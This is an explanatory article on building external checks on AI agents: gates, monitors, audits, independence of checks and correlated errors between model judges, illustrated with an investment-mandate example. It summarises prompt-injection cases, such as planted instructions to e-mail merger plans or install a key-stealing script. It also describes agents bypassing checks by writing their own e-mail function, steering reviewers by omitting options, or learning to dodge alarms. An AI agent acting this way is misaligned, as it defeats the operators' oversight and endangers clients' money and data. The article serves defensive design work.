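# Independent oversight of deployed AI agents: how to set up checks the agent cannot influence, and where they fail

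## What an external check on an AI agent is

An external check on an AI agent is a control whose rules, code, inputs and verdicts the agent cannot change. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions through software tools to complete a task. For example, a chatbot can answer a question about investment funds, but an agent that manages a portfolio can look up the client's holdings, compare funds and place the order itself. The operator, which is the firm or body that deploys the agent and is responsible for what it does, needs some way to catch the agent's mistakes before they cost somebody money, or at least to find them afterwards. It can build protection into the agent, and it can also use an external check.

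For example, a cautious investor has 200,000 euros with an asset manager that uses an AI agent. She has signed a mandate, which sets written limits on what the agent may do for her, and it allows at most 30% of her money in shares. She holds 50,000 euros in shares, or 25%. The agent now proposes to spend 40,000 euros of her cash on a fund.

Fees aside, her total is still 200,000 euros after the purchase, so the mandate allows another 10,000 euros in shares. If the fund holds only short-term government debt, her shares stay at 25% of her money, which is within the limit. If it holds only shares, she will have 90,000 euros in shares, or 45% of her money, which is 1.5 times the limit she agreed to. A mixed fund is acceptable if shares make up no more than a quarter of it.

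### How an agent acts

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) lists the usual parts of an agent: a language model that decides what to do next, a history of what it has done so far, a set of tools (database queries, web requests, e-mail, code execution) and often some longer-term memory. The model can only produce text, so to act it writes a tool call, which names a tool and the values to pass to it. For example, a call might name the tool for placing orders and give it a fund and an amount of 40,000 euros. An ordinary program runs the call on the broker's system and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step, and this repeats until the task is finished. Kaptein and colleagues call this sequence an execution path, and they have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

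After the model writes a call, nothing happens to the investor's money until the program runs it. An external check can run during that interval. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "candidate action" for a call that the system is about to run but that can still be blocked.

Testing an agent thoroughly before deployment is not enough, partly because the same agent may take a different path each time it gets the same task, so there is no single behaviour to test. The steps also affect one another. An agent that reads a confidential database and then e-mails a customer may have leaked the database. Neither step is wrong on its own, so nobody could spot the leak by looking at either one alone.

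### Why an instruction in the prompt is different

The simplest protection is an instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never let shares exceed 30% of the portfolio." This makes a breach less likely, but if the model misinterprets the instruction or ignores it, the prompt cannot block the order. Prompt injection can also override the instruction. In this kind of attack, someone plants commands in a document or web page that the agent will read, and the agent follows them.

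Palumbo and colleagues compared a prompt that forbade leaks with a program outside the agent that tested each tool call against fixed rules before letting it run. They gave an agent classified files and an e-mail tool, and asked it to summarise a document from outside and send the summary on. The document contained planted instructions, disguised as a mandatory compliance audit, to mail top-secret merger plans to an outside address. With the prompt, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With the external program, the plans did not leak in any trial under any of three configurations, and a harmless internal report still reached its recipient every time.

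Five trials on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, are weak evidence of how often a current model would fall for the trick. Prompting did much better on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, where a technique that repeats the user's request held the attack success rate to 14.1%. Adding the outside program cut that rate to 0.9%, but when nobody was attacking the agent, it completed only 62.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 83.7%.

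Developers often go beyond the prompt and add filters on the agent's output, or a step in which the model criticises its own plan. These too are guardrails, restrictions inside the agent's own prompt, model or program, and they depend on the agent. An agent that can write code can in principle write code that bypasses them. Even if the agent can't write code, the operator can't inspect, update or enforce them separately from the agent. Kaptein and colleagues call them "self-regulation" and see some value in them, because they reduce the number of bad calls that later checks have to catch.

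*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) draws the same distinction more sharply for finance. Its starting principle is that a model has no authority to make a trade just because it concludes the trade is a good idea. In the paper's design, the agent submits a structured proposal stating the asset, amount and recipient. A separate program with fixed rules checks the proposal against the mandate and, if it complies, issues a single-use permission that expires and covers only that proposal.

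Gong and colleagues ran 36 synthetic attacks through three set-ups. An agent with direct access to the payment step let all 36 through. When the checks sat in the agent's own orchestration layer, the program that runs the model and passes on its calls, 20 got through. The independent control stopped all 36, and all three set-ups accepted the eight legitimate transactions. The test used no live model, and, as Gong and colleagues point out, a mandatory mechanism will stop every attack of the kind it is built to block. The 20 attacks that got past the orchestration-layer checks are more informative. Those checks caught excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired mandates and missing approvals, but missed an out-of-date rulebook, an injected command to ignore the rules, a recipient or payment route that changed after the check had passed, and a reused approval.

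Permissions on the operator's own systems are outside the agent and can block its actions. An agent without permission to trade, for example, cannot trade. But most permissions don't vary with the particular case. The investor's agent needs permission to buy funds to do its job, and that permission also lets it buy this fund, so something else has to check the purchase itself.

### Before, during and after the action

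When a check acts determines what it can still prevent.

A gate is an external check that must approve an action before it takes effect. The investor's order waits while the gate compares it with her mandate, and if the gate refuses, no money moves. A gate causes some delay and some wrong refusals, and its decision can use only the information available at that moment. A manager who signs off orders is also a gate, provided the orders cannot go through without the signature.

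A monitor observes behaviour and raises alarms but does not approve each action. It runs alongside the agent, so a trading agent's order may well have reached the broker before anyone reads the alarm. The operator can then stop later orders, such as the same purchase for the next forty clients, or cancel this one if the broker still allows it. Because orders don't wait for the monitor, its analysis can take longer. It can also use signals too vague to justify refusing an order, such as an agent suddenly trading far more than it did last month.

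An audit is a later examination of records and outcomes by someone independent of those who run the agent. By then the investor already owns the fund. An audit can lead the firm to sell the fund, compensate her and fix the rule that let the order through, but it can prevent only future purchases. The auditor can use information that the gate and the monitor did not have on the day, such as a full list of the fund's holdings, if the fund has since published one.

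### What makes a gate trustworthy

Computer security researchers worked out the requirements for a gate more than fifty years ago. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel's report for the US Air Force, examined how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The panel worried that an authorized user who could write programs might write one that switched off the operating system's controls. An agent with valid credentials and the ability to run code is in much the same position. Even if the agent isn't hostile, a mistake or a planted instruction could lead it to switch off the controls.

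The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach data, another program or a device, the reference monitor compares the attempt with a list of what the user behind that program may do. The word "monitor" is confusing here, because the reference monitor blocks each attempt until it passes the check. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, credits the idea to work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning.

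Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter gives no protection. The system must call it every time, and any programs allowed to skip it become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they cannot know whether it meets the first two requirements.

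The commercial systems of the day did not meet these strict requirements. Anderson examines one of them, the GCOS III operating system on a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which resembles a reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and the memory check was off while most of the operating system ran, so programs could get around it. The operating system as a whole could not count as the check either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. Several teams had also broken into the system, which showed that it was not protected against tampering.

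All three faults have counterparts in agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that avoids the operator's e-mail tool by writing its own function for sending e-mail, so the message never reaches the check, even though the check itself works. An agent whose login also lets it edit the gate's settings can tamper with the gate. Size matters most when an operator considers using a second language model as the gate. People can read and test a rule that adds up the investor's shares and compares the total with 30%, but they cannot test a large model's judgement on every order it might see.

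The Air Force panel also listed the assumptions behind its principles: the system knows who its users are, the premises and communication lines are secure, and the hardware works. A gate for agents must also assume that the information it receives is true. The 1972 mechanism compared a request with a list of permissions held by the computer itself, but somebody has to tell a gate for agents whether a fund consists of shares. Palumbo and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on every relevant action passing through the check and on the check receiving accurate facts. A gate that meets all of the 1972 requirements will still approve the wrong purchase if its data is false.

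### Who runs the checks

Large firms customarily divide such work using the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. Management, the first line, runs the business and its controls. A specialist risk function, the second line, monitors and challenges management. Internal audit, the third line, gives the board independent assurance about both. The IIA replaced its older paper on the model with a revised version on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the core structure is unchanged.

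Gong and colleagues fit their control for agents into this scheme. Management owns the gate, the risk function can monitor its records, and internal auditors can rerun individual decisions. A check can therefore be external to the agent and still belong to the managers who want the agent to trade. The IIA's older paper described second-line roles, which include the risk function, as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. Internal audit comes closest to independence because it answers to the board.

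A check on the investor's order, whoever runs it, requires information about her holdings, what her mandate allows, the size of the order and the contents of the fund. The asset manager has the first three in its own records. For the contents of the fund, it relies on a data feed, which is a source of facts, such as prices and product descriptions, that the agent or its checks read.

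## Deciding what the check must be independent of

The gate on the investor's order runs outside the agent, but the agent may still influence its verdict. If the gate relies on the agent's description of the fund in the order, a wrong description produces a wrong verdict. A fault from elsewhere, such as an error in a data feed that both read, can also cause both to go wrong. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several checks at once because they share a part, a model or a data feed.

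In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI systems that write, defend and test software, Ghanem (2026) treats independence as a relation between a check and a particular agent. A check can be independent of one agent and closely tied to another. The operator therefore has to judge each pair separately, and again whenever the check or the agent gets a new model.

A team can decide what the check must be independent of by working backwards from its verdict. The team lists the program that produced the verdict, the rules and data it read, the machine it ran on, any model it called, and the people who can change any of these. For each item, the team asks whether the agent can alter it and whether a single fault could mislead both the agent and the check. If either answer is yes, the team fixes the problem or records that it remains, what could go wrong, and who accepted the risk.

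### Seven paths to look for

| Path | How the dependence shows | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and write access | Someone logged in as the agent can change a setting, a rule or a past verdict | Separate accounts, with the check's passwords and keys out of the agent's reach |
| The check's code and rules | The agent, or the model behind it, wrote or last edited them | A named person writes the rules from the mandate and a second person approves changes |
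| Text written by the agent | The verdict changes when someone rewords the agent's explanation but leaves the order alone | The check looks up the facts itself and ignores the explanation |
| Shared servers | The check slows down or stops when the agent overloads its machine | A separate machine |
| A shared underlying model | The check misses the agent's own errors more often than errors from other sources | A fixed rule where one is enough, or a model whose errors measurably differ |
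| Findings fed back into training or memory | Alarms become rarer, but audits find as many faults as before | A one-way channel from the agent to the monitor |
| Staff who report to the agent's owner | Reviewers drop findings or lose budget as a launch date approaches | A separate reporting line and budget |

Write access is the easiest to test. A tester logs in with the agent's credentials and tries to raise the 30% limit, then looks for indirect routes, such as a password in a file the agent can open. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), which is about testing AI systems before release, also proposes protecting the criteria and records from the software that performs the operation under review. In the investor's case, that software is the program that places orders.

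Rules can depend on the agent even when it has no access to them. Suppose the firm asked the agent's underlying model to turn the mandate into code, and the model took "shares" to mean only shares that the investor holds directly. The agent could then misread the mandate in the same way and buy a share fund, and the gate would approve it. Ghanem describes the same problem in software testing, where tests written by the same process as the code carry over that process's assumptions. Checking against a rule cannot reveal whether the rule is wrong, so Ghanem leaves that question to the people the system is for.

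An agent can also steer a decision without changing any rule. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), a paper from the bank Santander, assumes an agent that cannot modify the rules but controls which options people see and how it justifies them. For example, the agent could show a portfolio manager three funds that would all pass a check against the mandate, and leave out a cheaper fourth. The paper's design therefore generates the options outside the agent.

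Human reviewers are open to the same influence. Ghanem argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, and recommends that reviewers reach their own judgement first.

Feedback from the monitor to the agent is harder to cut off. Lu proposes silent monitoring, in which records of the agent's actions, tool calls and network activity flow to the monitor through a one-way channel. The monitor does not query the agent, change its inputs or rewards, or write findings anywhere the agent can read them, since any of these might reveal the monitoring and lead the agent to change its behaviour. It reports its findings to people instead, so they no longer correct the agent directly. The agent may still work out that it is being monitored.

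A gate has to give the agent some feedback, since the agent must learn that its order did not go through. The firm can reasonably tell it that the order would breach the 30% limit, which is not secret, while keeping the monitor's alarm thresholds private. Training needs more care because, if a developer rewards the agent for orders that raise no alarm, the agent may learn to avoid the alarm without changing the behaviour that caused it.

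Software engineering has a long-standing test for whether staff are independent. NASA's software handbook names technical, managerial and financial independence as the key parameters for outside verification. Roughly, the reviewers use their own expertise and methods, and the developer's management controls neither what they examine nor their budget. An outside auditor paid by the firm may still lack financial independence. A book from the National Academies Press defines independence as freedom to work without interference or restraint, and warns that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut this kind of review just when they need more of it.

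The firm applies the list to the investor's gate and finds that the gate takes the fund's description from the agent's order. The firm changes the gate to look up the fund in its own data feed instead. The agent can no longer influence the description, but it chose the fund after reading the same feed, so one wrong entry would still mislead both the agent and the gate. The firm records this shared dependence on the feed as unresolved.

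### When a second monitor adds something

People who doubt a monitor often add another. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives an exact condition for when this helps. Every monitor gives the same readings in some different situations, so those readings can't be used to tell them apart. Grouping situations that produce the same readings gives the monitor's partition. The join of several partitions keeps two situations in the same group only if none of the monitors can tell them apart.

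Suppose the investor's firm wants to distinguish four kinds of order. One monitor reads only the order's size, and another reads only the type of fund. A different supplier offers a third monitor, which also reads size.

| Order | First size monitor | Fund monitor | Second size monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual size, debt fund | usual | debt | usual |
| Usual size, share fund | usual | shares | usual |
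| Large, debt fund | large | debt | large |
| Large, share fund | large | shares | large |

The first size monitor divides the four orders into two groups of two. Adding the fund monitor splits both groups, so each order has its own combination of readings, provided the information about the fund is correct. The second size monitor splits neither group. Mahran's join criterion gives the general rule that a new monitor increases what the set can distinguish if and only if it separates at least one pair that none of the existing monitors can tell apart.

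The criterion covers only what monitors can tell apart, so it leaves out alarm thresholds and crashes. A monitor that can distinguish a share fund from a debt fund may still raise no alarm because its threshold is badly chosen. A duplicate size monitor on another server adds nothing to the join, but it is useful if the first one crashes.

The same reasoning applies to explanations. Mahran points out that asking a model to explain itself in a text stream it already controls adds no independent channel, whereas a log it cannot write to does. A related result shows that an agent can use one channel to hide only the distinctions that all the other channels miss.

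### What two checks miss together

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faulty orders. If their misses are independent, 1% of faulty orders (0.10 × 0.10) get past both checks, or 100 out of 10,000.

Now suppose half of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a data feed that labels some share funds as debt funds. That cause makes both checks miss the same 5% of faulty orders. Each check also misses another 5% for unrelated reasons, and those misses coincide by chance in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of cases. Together they miss about 0.05 + 0.0025 = 0.0525, or 5.25%. This lets 525 faulty orders through, more than five times as many as before, although each check still misses only 10% on its own.

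A third check with the same weakness would hardly help. It would reduce the joint misses only to 0.05 + 0.05³, or just over 5%, whereas three independent checks would miss 0.1%. Halving the misses from the shared cause would help much more, cutting the joint misses of the original two checks to 0.025 + 0.0025, or 2.75%.

Ghanem gives the general formula for how often an agent errs and a check misses the error, which also applies to two checks. The joint failure rate is the product of the two separate rates plus their covariance, which measures how much they tend to fail on the same cases. In the example, the product is 1% and the covariance adds 4.25 percentage points. The covariance is usually positive even when separate teams build the two checks, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the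 same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent.

The formula also suggests a test, which is to divide the rate at which the check misses the agent's own errors by the rate at which it misses comparable errors from another source. A ratio of one indicates independence. If a check misses 30% of the agent's errors but only 10% of the others, the ratio is three, and the agent and the check share a weakness.

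### How often language models make the same mistakes

The shared cause may be the model itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models give higher marks to models that resemble them. They asked 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, each once as multiple choice and once for a free-text answer. Nine models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

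To measure resemblance, they used the multiple-choice answers. Raw agreement would mislead, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. They therefore calculated

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Zero means that the two agree no more than independent models would. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

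Marks rose with similarity for every judge, and the average correlation was 0.84. Better models might deserve better marks and also resemble the judge more, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant. In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. The study does not prove that similarity causes the higher marks. Proving that would require making a model less similar without also making it worse.

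Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% from guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

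These studies used models that are now old, and they measured something slightly different from what a firm with two checks needs to know, which is how often both are wrong about the same case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this with newer models, which were asked to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

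In the earlier calculation, if two checks each miss 10% of faults, the share that both miss is 0.01 plus 0.09 times the correlation between their errors. In the shared data feed example, that correlation is 0.47. If it were 0.56, both checks would miss about 6% of faults.

Errors in the answer key may account for part of that correlation. When judges are right 92% of the time, a few wrong entries in the key would make all of them appear to err together. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting up to 10% of the key hardly changed the correlation, but they tested ten judges built from small models, which made far more errors to begin with. The correlation among those ten was 0.21, so together they provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges.

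The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07. But the small models were right just 66% of the time, so a gate that required approval from both would refuse many good orders.

Other work from 2026 also suggests that choosing a checker from a different developer is not enough to make its errors independent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), adding an auditor from another model family did not reduce the share of incorrect verdicts. The errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model, which come from different developers, were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judging model.

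Using the same model twice is worse than using two different models, at least for writing code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs from twelve models on 224 problems, and programs from the same model failed together more often than programs from different models. Even with different models, majority voting delivered less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

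A different model is therefore worth having, but the operator has to measure how different its errors are. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) sensibly proposes assuming that checks from one model family have highly or even completely correlated failures, unless there is better evidence. A fixed rule, such as the 30% limit, avoids this problem where it is sufficient, because it does not share a language model's blind spots.

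### What full separation costs

Closing every path has drawbacks, and the first is that the gate loses context. Suppose the agent plans to sell 30,000 euros of the investor's existing shares and put 40,000 euros into a share fund. She would end up with 60,000 euros in shares, exactly 30% of her money. If the sale is still pending, a gate that uses only her current holdings calculates 45% and blocks the purchase. The agent's explanation would clear this up, but the gate doesn't use it. The broker's own list of pending orders is a better source because the agent cannot rewrite it, although a pending sale may still fail.

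Lu notes that using several different supervisors also takes more computing and human review, and makes decisions slower. More separation doesn't always help. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) kept a rule-based monitor apart from the components that plan and carry out the work, because merging them would have lost independent oversight. But splitting the planning component in two added overhead with no measurable gain in quality. The monitor still shares the system's working state with the other components, so it is only partly separate.

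A second check can help a lot even if it is only partly independent of the first. In the earlier calculation, adding a check that shares half its misses with the first cuts the misses from 10% to 5.25%. Ghanem reports an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which AI coding agents wrote many versions of one program. The versions often failed together, but a majority vote among three reduced average failures from about 387 to 131.

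Anthropic uses a partly independent check in Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks actions in place of a person. Both models come from the same developer, so they may share blind spots. However, the second model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's other messages and the tool results, so the agent cannot use them to sway the decision, though it still writes the tool calls. To save time, a quick first pass clears most actions, and the second model reasons at length only about the ones flagged.

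According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, this check caught 89% of dangerous commands in a company experiment, while 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6%. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at stake, which may have made them less careful. The experiment also swapped in a clearly dangerous command partway through each session, so it shows that the check can catch planted dangers but does not measure how often the check misses mistakes the agent itself would make.

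## Stopping an action before it takes effect

A gate can stop the investor's purchase only if the agent has no other way of placing it. If the agent holds a password or key that the broker accepts, it can bypass the gate and send the order itself, so the firm has to take those credentials away first. In Gong and colleagues' design, Authority-Inference Separation, the agent can propose a trade, but only a separate program can authorise it.

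### From proposal to order

The agent first fills in a typed proposal, a form with fixed fields. For the investor's purchase, the form lists the fund, the amount, her account and the broker that will receive the order. It also identifies the agent, the mandate it acts under and the person at the firm responsible for that mandate. The agent can attach its reasons for the purchase. The gate does not use them, but the firm keeps them in case someone later investigates the trade.

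*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for using a form. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A gate that used the agent's code to predict whether the agent would ever break the mandate would therefore fail on some programs. But a short program can always check whether an order for 40,000 euros of a particular fund exceeds a limit.

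The gate then checks that the firm has registered this agent for this kind of work, that the mandate is still in force, and that the order is within the limits. It also checks that any approval the trade needs has come from someone entitled to give it, and that it is applying the current version of the rules.

Suppose the data feed correctly lists the fund as 80% shares. The purchase would add 32,000 euros in shares (0.80 × 40,000) to the 50,000 euros the investor already holds, bringing her total to 82,000 euros, or 41% of her 200,000 euros. The gate blocks the order before it reaches the broker and returns a reason code, a fixed label meaning that the order would exceed the share limit.

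The agent can use the reason code to propose a smaller investment. The investor has room for another 10,000 euros in shares, so she can put up to 12,500 euros into this fund (10,000 / 0.80). If the agent proposes 12,500 euros, her shares come to 30% and the gate approves.

An approval is a digitally signed authorisation for one order. It contains an expiry time, a single-use serial number and a hash of the proposal. The hash is a short code computed from the proposal's contents, so changing any field changes the hash. The program that passes orders to the broker sends the order only if the signature is genuine, the hash matches the order, the authorisation has not expired and the serial number has not been used. It marks the number as used at the moment it accepts the order, so two copies that arrive together cannot both go through.

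This second check prevents problems that the first one can't. If someone changes the amount from 12,500 to 40,000 euros after the gate has approved it, the hash no longer matches. If the agent submits the same authorisation twice, the check rejects the second purchase, which would take the investor's shares to 70,000 euros, or 35%, because the serial number has already been used. The expiry time stops the agent from using an old approval after her holdings have changed.

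Two different proposals can still cause trouble if they arrive at the same time. Suppose the agent proposes putting 12,500 euros into each of two similar funds before either order has gone through. Each proposal passes on its own because the investor still holds 50,000 euros in shares when the gate checks it, but together the two orders also take her to 35%. The gate therefore has to count approved orders that are still pending as well as current holdings. Gong and colleagues did not test simultaneous requests.

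The gate will sometimes be unable to read the mandate or the client's holdings, for instance during an outage. Gong and colleagues recommend that it then refuse the order. Clients may still need to trade, so the firm should prepare a manual route with its own approvers and records. Otherwise staff may improvise one that bypasses the checks. The firm also has to protect the gate's signing key, because anyone with it could authorise any trade.

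Agents that run on a schedule need permission to work when nobody is present. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose two levels of permission. The owner signs a long-term permission that cannot be used on its own to place orders. At the start of each run, the system uses this permission to create a short-lived credential tied to the current rules. If an investor lowers her share limit, the new limit applies from the agent's next run, and nobody has to set up the agent again. Kaul and colleagues have not yet reported any test results.

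### How the design performed in tests

Gong and colleagues wrote 48 test cases, 12 in each of four areas: company treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. Each group of 12 contained two legitimate proposals, nine attacks and one case in which a valid payment went through but the service it paid for never arrived. The 36 attacks are the ones described earlier, and the table compares the same three set-ups. The set-up labelled "Prompt policy" has its checks in the orchestration layer.

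| Result | Direct access | Prompt policy | Separate gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised proposals accepted | 36 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Reused approvals accepted | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Changes of recipient or payment route accepted | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Legitimate proposals accepted | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Undelivered services marked as complete | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
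| Decisions that someone could rerun from the records | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

The attacks in the second and third rows are among the 36 in the first, and they account for 12 of the 20 that got past the prompt policy. That set-up checked each proposal once and could not detect a later change or a second use.

The undelivered services are a different kind of failure, because the payments were legitimate and the gate correctly allowed them. The design caught the problem afterwards because it required evidence of delivery before closing a case.

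Gong and colleagues did not use a live model, simulate stolen keys, colluding staff or a compromised gate, or measure delay. Their test included only eight legitimate proposals, which is too few to show how often the gate would block good orders in practice. They do not claim that the design is effective in production.

They also tested how much of this process an outsider could verify from a blockchain, a shared transaction record that no single firm controls. They looked at payments on Base, a public blockchain, made through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. They collected 1,700 recent transactions from 18 addresses that submit such payments. Of these, 1,507 succeeded, and 1,193 fitted the pattern of a signed transfer in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The median payment was 10 cents and the total was about 471 dollars. One recipient received 61% of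 the payments.

For each of the 1,193 transfers, anyone could confirm the payer's and recipient's addresses, the amount, and the authorisation's validity period and single-use number. But the ledger did not show whether an agent or a person had started the payment, what mandate applied, whether anyone had checked the rules or whether the service was delivered. The sample was not random, so it is weak evidence about x402 payments in general. It still shows that a public record can prove that a payment matched its authorisation without proving that anyone had the right to authorise it. Gong and colleagues see less value in a blockchain when one institution controls all the systems involved. An asset manager that runs both the gate and the connection to its broker can use an ordinary signed authorisation.

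### Rules for one action or a whole sequence

The gate can enforce the 30% limit by checking one order at a time, because the investor's current holdings already reflect her past trades. Other rules depend on earlier steps that an account balance doesn't show. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a financial institution that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but confidential information may have passed from the advisory side to the trading side.

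Kaptein and colleagues define a rule as a function of which agent is acting, what it has done so far, what it proposes to do next and the state of the organisation, which can include what other agents have done. Ordinary access permissions are a special case that ignores what the agent has done so far.

Palumbo and colleagues built a gate that applies such rules. It keeps a graph of everything the agent reads, writes and does, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. One rule blocks an e-mail to an outside address if the arrows lead back to both an untrusted document and a confidential file. The gate follows the arrows through any number of steps, so the agent cannot avoid the rule by summarising the file and then summarising the summary. If one rule allows an action and another forbids it, the gate blocks the action.

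Enforcing rules this way can make an agent more useful. On a customer-service benchmark whose rules run to hundreds of lines, the gate raised the share of tasks that agents completed correctly from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a retailer. Agents received an explanation when the gate refused an action, which may have helped them correct themselves. The precise wording of the rules also affects how many tasks agents complete. On AgentDojo, this gate reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed to 62.5%, and a stricter rule on information flow reduced it to 33.2%.

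*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) shows why looking at a command on its own can be misleading. In its example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, and the gate allows it. The agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report and runs the same upload command again. The gate blocks the second upload because the file now contains confidential data.

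To find out what a command does, one system runs it in a disposable copy of the computer's files and holds back any network requests. If the rules allow everything the command did, the system applies the changes and sends the requests. Otherwise it discards them. It also labels files by sensitivity and carries the labels along when data moves from one file to another.

Tracking history this way leads to some unnecessary refusals, because the system treats anything a program has read as a possible influence on what it writes next. If an agent searches every file on the computer for a word, it counts as having read the secret files too, and the system may block its later actions.

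### Refusing an action or holding it

Kaul and colleagues describe a gate that can allow an action, refuse it, or hold it for a person to review. The gate combines the verdicts of several sets of rules and applies the most restrictive one. A reviewer can approve an action held for review but cannot override a refusal. In the investor's case, a portfolio manager could approve an unusually large order, but not one that would take the investor to 41% in shares unless she changed her mandate first.

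Holding an action also gives the gate time to check what happens next. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent following a set-up guide from the internet that tells it to install a script that will run every time the agent saves a version of its code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing to install them would disrupt ordinary work. Instead, the gate saves the script in a copy of the project that only the agent can see, and the agent continues. When the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside address, the gate blocks the attempt and discards the script.

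On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, this approach cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as without any protection. When Hempel and colleagues changed the gate to refuse uncertain actions instead of holding them, the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, and the attack success rate hardly changed. They ran each configuration only once, though, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model.

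Holding an action works less well when later steps depend on its result, because the agent has to continue with a placeholder. The more often this happens, the more likely the task is to fail. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, those with one held action succeeded at 90% of their usual rate, and those with two or more at 62%.

A fund purchase is a hard case because an agent that assumes a held order has gone through may plan further trades around a fund the investor does not own. It is safer for the agent to wait. The investor's holdings may also change while the order is held, so the gate should repeat its calculation before releasing it.

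### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

Sistla and colleagues compared their fixed rules with a language model on the same recorded runs of coding agents. The model, Claude Sonnet 5, ran the auto mode check from Claude Code, once with the default instructions and once with the full text of the fixed rules.

| Check | Attacks caught, out of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, out of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
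| Fixed rules | 100% | 4.7% |
| Model with default instructions | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Model with the same rules | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Giving the model the rules made it block fewer harmless runs but miss more attacks, because it applied the list of permitted websites inconsistently. With or without the rules, it missed attacks hidden inside scripts and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run.

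The comparison favours the fixed rules in two ways. First, it includes only runs in which Sistla and colleagues' system could trace every action. By their count, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require understanding the content, which no fixed rule can do. For example, an agent that makes a malicious change to a file it has permission to edit breaks no rule about where data may go. Second, they refined their rules by running them on the benchmark's recordings, so the rules would probably score below 100% on new attacks.

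Fixed rules are easier to repair than a model, which may make a similar mistake again even after someone rewrites its instructions. Sistla and colleagues also asked an AI agent to find ways around their system. It succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third, because each success exposed a specific gap in the tracing that the researchers could close.

The investor's 30% limit on shares belongs in a fixed rule because checking it takes only simple arithmetic. Whether a fund suits a cautious person is harder to reduce to a rule. A fund of risky corporate bonds, for example, would pass the limit because it contains no shares. Gong and colleagues leave suitability to separate monitoring because, they argue, judging it often requires comparison or hindsight.

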